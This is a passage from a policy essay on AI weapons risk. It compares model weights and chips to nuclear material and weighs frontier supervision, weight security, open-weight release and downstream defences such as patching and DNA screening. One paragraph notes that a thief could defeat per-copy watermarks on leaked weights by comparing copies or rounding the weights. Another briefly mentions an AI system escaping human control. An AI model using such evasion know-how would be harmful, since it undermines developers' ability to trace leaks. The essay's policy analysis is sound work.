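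Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that nonproliferation can gain a few months at most, so governments should mainly invest in defences across society. Their estimate depends on companies continuing to publish strong models, and some Chinese developers have begun to withhold theirs. The delay could therefore be longer than they think. But even a two-year delay would be much shorter than the 80 years of protection that uranium's physical properties have given.

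They may also go too far in saying that there is no physical bottleneck, since building a frontier model takes a great many chips. The claim is much more plausible for a model that already exists.

### Whether chips are a better match

AI chips resemble uranium much more than weights do, in that they can't be copied, police can seize them, and only a few companies make the best ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds that manufacturers can design chips to report their location, which is impossible with uranium. It also cites a correlation of more than 95% between the computing used to train a model and its scores on standard tests, and likens this to how the amount of fissile material affects a bomb's power.

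The comparison holds for training a frontier model, as Toner accepts. It is much weaker for small actors. Someone with 1% of the uranium needed for a bomb can't build one, but 1% of the chips needed for a frontier model is enough to train a worse model, or to run a good one that someone else has trained. The correlation is about training, so it doesn't show how many chips a person needs to run a finished model.

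Chips are also ordinary goods. Universities, film studios and gamers buy them by the million, while hardly anybody outside the nuclear industry has a reason to own highly enriched uranium. People can also use chips remotely, so a government that knew where every chip was still wouldn't know who was renting them, whereas a group that wants to use uranium has to physically possess it.

For a lone plotter with 200 questions to ask a model, chips are more like machine tools than fissile material. A bomb-maker needs machine tools too, but they are too common to guard.

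### Tracing a stolen model

Lieber and Press's argument would carry over to weights only if investigators could trace an attacker's model to its source. If police had the file, they could often identify the model, because its developer could compare the weights with its own copy, and fine-tuning methods such as LoRA leave most of them unchanged.

Finding out who leaked a model is harder, because the copies are normally identical. A developer could make tiny changes to the copy at each site, so that a leaked file could be traced to where it came from. Mistral seems to have done something like this, since its chief executive said its leaked model carried a watermark. But a thief trying to hide the source could compare two copies to find the marks, or round the weights more coarsely, which people already do to fit models on smaller machines.

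Investigators may never see the weights file, because an attacker can run the model privately and then delete it. Text alone is poor evidence of which model produced it, especially if the attacker used a distilled version. Uranium, by contrast, leaves physical evidence even after a bomb has gone off.

Ordinary detective work might make up for some of this, because a theft of weights would leave access logs, payment records and people who might talk. But investigators of a nuclear attack would start with a very short list of suspects, whereas if a good enough open-weight model existed, anyone who had posted a copy could be the supplier. A state that had secretly given stolen weights to terrorists could plausibly blame one of them. States therefore have less reason to fear being traced through weights than through a bomb, at least once comparable models are public.

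The threat of punishment works better against the company that held the model. If the company kept the leaked model private, investigators can identify it even if they never find the thief, and fining a company or revoking its licence is far easier than attacking a country. Allison's question about stolen weapons therefore has a more practical answer for AI developers than for nuclear states. The same drawback applies, since a company facing a heavy fine for any theft may keep quiet about it. Penalising careless security and late reporting, but not the theft itself, would reduce the incentive to stay quiet.

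### Which lessons carry over

Bunn's strongest reason for guarding nuclear material at its source is that its location is known until someone steals it. This applies even more to model weights, because police can recover a stolen canister but not every copy of a file. If a developer never publishes a model, almost all of the protection has to be in place before the first leak.

Bunn's advice about where to concentrate security also applies to weights. Terrorists are likely to choose the weakest site, so average security matters little. A site with material for 1,000 bombs is hardly riskier than one with material for ten. Reducing the number of sites allows better protection for those that remain. An AI developer can similarly choose how many data centres hold a full copy of its weights and how many employees can access one. Insiders account for nearly half of the acquisition risk in Bunn's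 example, and in the thefts he knew of, outsiders had help from inside. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks also came from people with access.

Guarding weights doesn't give the lasting protection that guarding fissile material does. Uranium that a government locked up in 1994 is just as worth guarding today, but a model's weights are worth guarding from small actors only until those actors can download an equally good model, which has recently taken months. Guarding weights can delay a dangerous capability, so a calculation like Bunn's has to include how long the delay lasts and what defenders do with it.

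Nuclear policy concentrates on material largely because bomb-making knowledge had already spread. In a biological attack, a model supplies knowledge, so the closest equivalent to uranium is the biological material rather than the model's weights. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to screen orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials. The match isn't perfect because, unlike uranium, bacteria multiply, so a tiny sample can be enough. But Aum Shinrikyo probably never got a dangerous strain, despite its wealth.

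## Where enforcement effort should go

Guarding model weights and screening orders for dangerous materials both make an attack harder, but at different stages. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. For example, a criminal might use a model to write convincing emails, trick an arms maker's staff into giving up a password, and sell the company's files to a hostile state.

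Governments can put enforcement effort in three places. They can supervise the few companies that build frontier models. They can make developers guard their weights or limit what they publish. They can also act after a capability has spread, for example by catching offenders, screening orders, patching software and preparing for outbreaks. Almost nobody proposes only one of these, and the disagreement is mostly about how far governments should restrict models and how far they should prepare for them.

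### Supervising the frontier projects

Frontier projects are the easiest to supervise, because a handful of rich firms run them in data centres that are hard to hide. Inspectors can test a model before its release and warn everyone else about coming dangers. Supervision also covers dangers that probably only a frontier developer can create, such as a system that escapes human control, but it does nothing directly to stop a terrorist cell.

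Supervision of any particular capability stops working once many developers can reach it. On Epoch AI's projection, a government that set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP would have about seven times as many models to supervise in 2030 as in 2027, and would eventually be inspecting universities and hobbyists. If it raised the threshold along with the frontier, the list would stay short but leave out older models that were still dangerous. Bernardi and colleagues think a threshold that moves with the frontier is more workable, as long as society also adapts to the models below it.

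Testing a few large companies restricts liberty only a little, but the restriction grows when a government can also forbid a release. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They put voluntary testing before release low on this scale and licences for open-weight models high. The American order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 would also rank fairly high, because it cut off every customer, nearly all of whom had presumably done nothing wrong, and came from a government department rather than Congress.

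### Guarding weights and limiting their release

Security against theft puts almost no burden on the public. The developer bears it, mainly as expense and slower work, and has its own reasons to protect an expensive product. Security stops helping against small actors when they can download an equally good model. Until then there is hardly any argument against it, and even people who want open models rarely defend theft.

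Limiting what developers publish could stop far more people from getting a model, but it would also sacrifice more of the benefits. Revolut, a British financial company, says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from American hosted models to Chinese open-weight ones, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. Tse and colleagues write that open weights let people keep sensitive data on their own premises and adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. Qi Haotian, in the Brookings essays, worries that rules focused on restriction would hold back poorer countries.

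Open-weight models can also protect political freedom. A government can order a provider to cut off a dissident's account, but it can't easily take back a model on the dissident's own computer. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026) overstates this by calling open-weight models the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism, since activists fought authoritarian governments long before AI.

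In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued that the greater risk at present comes from restricting open models, which would harm innovation and liberty. It said concerns about hacking apply to AI in general, so the law shouldn't favor closed models over open ones. It also argued that open models give customers more choice and make it harder for a government to control access to information. If American companies couldn't publish competitive models, it said, users at home and abroad would choose models from other countries.

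Cato is right that both open and closed models can help an attacker. But a provider can close an account on a hosted model, while nobody can cut off access to a downloaded copy, so treating the two differently isn't arbitrary. Cato also cites a finding that open models reach more than 90% of closed models' performance, which supports the claim that they are useful but also means that a small actor gives up little by using one. The article doesn't address what should happen if a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, which is the hardest case for its position.

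A similar exchange took place over security. An Anthropic executive said that open weights carry "more risk by definition", and Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, an open-source body, replied that people can fix flaws they can see. That helps a business that wants to run a model safely, but it doesn't address the risk from someone who downloads the model to attack others, because that person has no wish to fix it.

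*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, takes the opposite view from Cato's and supports strict nonproliferation. It proposes that governments agree never to allow the release of weights of models above certain capability levels, such as a model as good as an expert virologist. It argues that wide access makes sense for technology that mostly helps defenders, but not for technology that helps attackers cause catastrophes. It puts biology in the second group because a virus copies itself while scientists are still working on a cure.

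Kapoor and Narayanan fear that such a rule would expand. They ask whether supporters would go on to require approval for every new model, or restrict where AI researchers can travel. They also cite a 1995 US Senate bill, introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing, whose first draft would have made it a crime to put bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower law that applies to people who knowingly help with a crime. Their other precedent is the US government's limits on exporting encryption software, most of which it dropped after encryption had become the basis of online banking and shopping.

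A rule limited to virology would at least have a clear stopping point. It would also preserve most of the benefits of open models, since a bank's programmers, for example, don't need expertise in virology. The encryption precedent fits hacking better than biology. Encryption protected far more people than it endangered, and the same may be true of a model that finds software flaws, but it's hard to see how a private copy of a model with expert virology skills would protect most people who had one. Medical researchers would lose some access, though they could use a hosted version after proving who they are.

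The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence that restriction can hurt defenders, since hosted models refused to help the company investigate. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, suggests two remedies that don't require publishing weights. Hospitals, utilities and emergency teams could keep a vetted model on their own computers, or providers could offer an emergency mode to people whose identity they had already checked. Neither would help a volunteer who maintains a widely used program but hasn't been approved for access.

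The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American laboratories the protection from competition law that they want so they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would probably suit ordinary businesses. Its effect on small actors depends on whether the evaluators could actually refuse a release, and on how they treated a model only slightly more dangerous than those already available.

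Governments have less choice than this debate implies, because the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese. China's draft export ban and the companies' own release rules will probably matter more in the next year than any American decision.

### Working downstream

Bernardi and colleagues sort downstream measures into avoidance, which makes a harmful use harder or more costly, defence, which makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy, which limits the damage. Against terrorists who hack a power grid, avoidance includes agreements between countries to prosecute them. Defence includes using AI to find and repair flaws before the attackers find them. Remedy includes backup generators for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

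These measures work whatever model the attacker uses, and most would help even if the attacker used none. They also don't depend on a foreign company withholding its weights, and they stay useful as capabilities get cheaper. A hospital with a generator, for example, keeps its power whether the attack cost $100 or $100 million.

Each downstream measure has a weakness. Punishment doesn't deter someone who expects to die. Screening DNA orders fails if one supplier sells without asking questions. Preparing for outbreaks doesn't prevent an attack, though it can greatly reduce deaths. Patching fails wherever nobody can install the patch. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang explain that some machines can't stop running for an update, some software was written by companies that no longer exist, and some equipment works only with an old version. They call the delay "patch lag" and say it can last for decades.

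They use patch lag to argue that defenders can't win by having equal access to AI, since an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw. Kapoor and Narayanan reply with the history of *fuzzers*, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge amounts of unexpected input. Fuzzers have been better than people at this for years, and anyone can download them, yet they have mainly helped defenders. This precedent applies well to browsers and operating systems, which have professional maintainers, but much less to a small water company. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk and need public help.

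They also argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. This argument is strong in biology, where a plotter has to get through every step, so each added obstacle lowers the chance of success. It is weaker in hacking, where the attacker can pick the worst-defended of 1,000 hospitals. Good backups and a practised recovery plan matter a lot there because they limit the damage when one hospital's defences fail.

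Most downstream work takes money and effort but doesn't restrict people's liberty. Catching plotters before they act is the exception, because the police have to watch people to do it. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note that terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped to expand the FBI's surveillance. A government that relied on finding every dangerous user of a downloaded model would have to inspect many private computers, which could restrict freedom more than a rule about publishing weights. Screening orders at a few DNA suppliers, by contrast, affects only their customers.

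A practical objection is that governments talk about resilience and then don't fund it. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after the harm was well understood. Kapoor and Narayanan accept the criticism for the United States. Resilience needs money from Congress and cooperation from many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies, and voters may enjoy seeing the companies that create the risk bear the burden. They answer that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. That's fair, but a government deciding what to do this year has to allow for the possibility that policymaking won't improve.

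### Whether a few months are enough

Toner's adaptation buffer combines restriction with preparation. While a capability exists only at the frontier, governments and companies know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

For hacking, she suggests teaching infrastructure companies about the attacks they will face, building the best models' abilities into ordinary security software, and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for new diseases, and investing in treatments that work against many pathogens. She says she isn't an expert in either field and means these suggestions as a sketch.

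Some defenders are already using the buffer. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive work. Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the government and critical infrastructure. According to Commey, the announcement gave no figures on how quickly the flaws were fixed.

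One objection is that open-weight models follow the frontier by a few months, which is too short a time to rebuild a country's hospitals or develop a vaccine. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving defenders early access to AI, warns that defenders often adopt new tools later than attackers, partly because of legal uncertainty and a lack of trust in the tools.

Commey's mathematical model helps to show when the objection is right. A developer gives a new model to selected defenders and publishes the weights after a window of *τ* years. The defenders finish protecting themselves at an average rate of *μ* times a year, so they need 1/*μ* years on average. Meanwhile, an adversary finds an equally good model elsewhere at a rate of *λ*. The chance that the defenders finish before the adversary gets any such model is

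P = *μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

The fraction is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no deadline, and the part in brackets allows for the deadline. Commey's illustrative values are *μ* = 2.5 (about five months of work for the defenders) and *λ* = 0.95 (about a year for a sophisticated adversary). The table also includes a slow defender who needs two years (*μ* = 0.5) and a small actor who can't steal or build a substitute and has to wait for publication (*λ* = 0).

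| Window before publication | Fast defender, sophisticated adversary | Slow defender, sophisticated adversary | Fast defender, small actor | Slow defender, small actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 60% | 18% | 71% | 22% |
| 1 year | 70% | 26% | 92% | 39% |
| 2 years | 72% | 33% | 99% | 63% |

A six-month window is enough for most fast defenders but too short for most slow ones. Speeding up a slow defender helps more than extending the window. The faster defender's chance of being ready for a small actor within six months rises from 22% to 71%, while giving a slow defender two years raises the chance only to 63%.

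The table is also relevant to Commey's main warning, that withholding a model can delay defenders more than adversaries. This could happen when the adversary is a foreign state or a rich gang, which may steal a model, distil one or use a foreign release while a small security team has to wait. It's much less likely with small, scattered actors, because they mostly have no other way to get such a model. Commey accepts that publishing a model gives these actors nearly its full benefit.

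Commey also compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18% and nearly unrestricted release in 7%. When Commey widened or narrowed the assumptions, the share in which permanent control came out best ranged from 8% to 32%. Given these figures, it is hard to believe that one policy is right for every model, but a government can't use them to determine which policy is right.

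Toner also replies to the objection that the buffer can begin before the model comes out. Better forecasts and trials of how much a model helps novices let defenders start earlier. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. Bernardi and colleagues mention that two American research agencies began paying for AI tools to protect infrastructure before attackers had comparable ones. Much of the work also doesn't depend on knowing the particular model, so a government can, for example, stockpile masks now.

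Even so, a few months is probably too short for the slowest work in biology, such as developing and testing new treatments. Attackers could also suddenly learn to get much more out of a model they already have, as Toner admits. The right delay therefore seems to depend on the work defenders must do. A few months may be reasonable for a model that mainly threatens well-maintained software, but a model that threatens human health justifies a delay of years if governments can get one.

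The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang concede that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution" but gives policymakers time to make society more resilient, though they still want a firmer ban on the most dangerous weights than Toner does. Özcan and colleagues take a similar position to both, writing that preparation should reinforce controls at the source and not replace them. Bengio and colleagues expect some incidents despite safeguards, so even strict nonproliferationists have reason to prepare.

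### An invented example

Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how deterrence, defence and denial at the source differ. Suppose that 100 groups would like to carry out a mass-casualty attack, and each has an independent 0.002 chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

If threats of punishment deter half of the groups, 50 are left and the chance that any of them succeeds falls to 9.5%. If better defences instead halve each group's chance of success to 0.001, the overall chance is also 9.5%. When every group is equally weak, a government can choose whichever is cheaper. Defence may have a small extra benefit, since some groups will give up if they expect to fail.

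If one of the 100 were replaced by a more capable group that nobody can deter and that has a 0.1 chance of success, the chance that at least one group succeeds would rise to 26%. Even if threats deterred all the other 99, the chance would still be 10%. Halving every group's chance through defence, including the strong group's, would bring it down to 14%. Deterring all 99 would reduce the risk more, but seems much harder to achieve.

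Threats tend to work on the people who have the most to lose, and there's no reason to think those people are the most dangerous. Counting how many groups a policy deters can therefore be misleading. In this example, the one strong group accounts for about a third of the expected attacks.

Denial at the source affects how many groups become strong. Suppose the strong group owes its ability to a capable AI model, and the same model would make four of the other groups strong too. With five strong groups and 95 weak ones, the yearly chance is 51%, and deterring all the weak ones would leave it at 41%. Keeping the model away from those four groups would lower the chance more than deterring all the weak ones.

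However, denial is usually temporary. In the earlier example of one strong group and 99 weak ones, suppose that without the model every group has a tenth of its usual chance, and that a set of defences halves every group's chance but takes two years to build. The table gives the chance of at least one attack in five years.

| What the government does | Chance of at least one attack in five years |
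|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% |
| Delays the model by two years, builds no defences | 62% |
| Builds defences, no delay | 65% |
| Builds defences and delays the model by six months | 60% |
| Builds defences and delays the model by two years | 40% |

Delay and defences each leave a high risk on their own, because delay only postpones the danger and the defences take two years. A six-month delay therefore adds little here, which is the strongest version of the complaint that months are too short. If the defences took only six months, a six-month delay would cover the whole gap.

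The example treats groups as independent, but one group's success would teach and encourage others. It also counts all attacks equally, so preparing for outbreaks gets no credit for making an attack less deadly. The numbers are invented, and a government that believed only weak groups existed would reach a different answer. They are useful mainly for checking whether an argument is consistent.

### How the priority changes with what small actors can do

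The best place for extra effort depends on how small actors get dangerous models, which may vary by capability. A small group with the right skills could train its own specialised protein model. For now, small actors are most likely to get a dangerous general-purpose model by adapting a published one. Theft would matter most if developers stopped publishing the weights of strong models.

In the table below, supervising frontier AI is never the top priority against small actors, but it supports the other measures. Testing frontier models can give defenders warning, and inspectors can check whether a company guards its weights as well as it claims. Supervision may still come first for other reasons, such as rivalry between states or the risk of losing control of an AI system.

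| What small actors can do | Effort that gains priority | What the other efforts still contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Train a dangerous model themselves | Downstream work: screening orders, patching, preparing for outbreaks, and prosecuting offenders | Frontier tests give early warning. Guarding weights adds little, though restricting the most dangerous training data may help. |
| Only fine-tune published models | Release decisions: worst-case tests before publication, filtered training data, and pressure on the few companies able to publish strong weights | Downstream work deals with copies already in circulation. Frontier tests show what open models may match within months. |
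| Only steal weights | Security at the laboratories, especially against insiders, and prosecution of thieves and buyers | Inspectors check that the security is real. Downstream work covers the thefts that succeed. |
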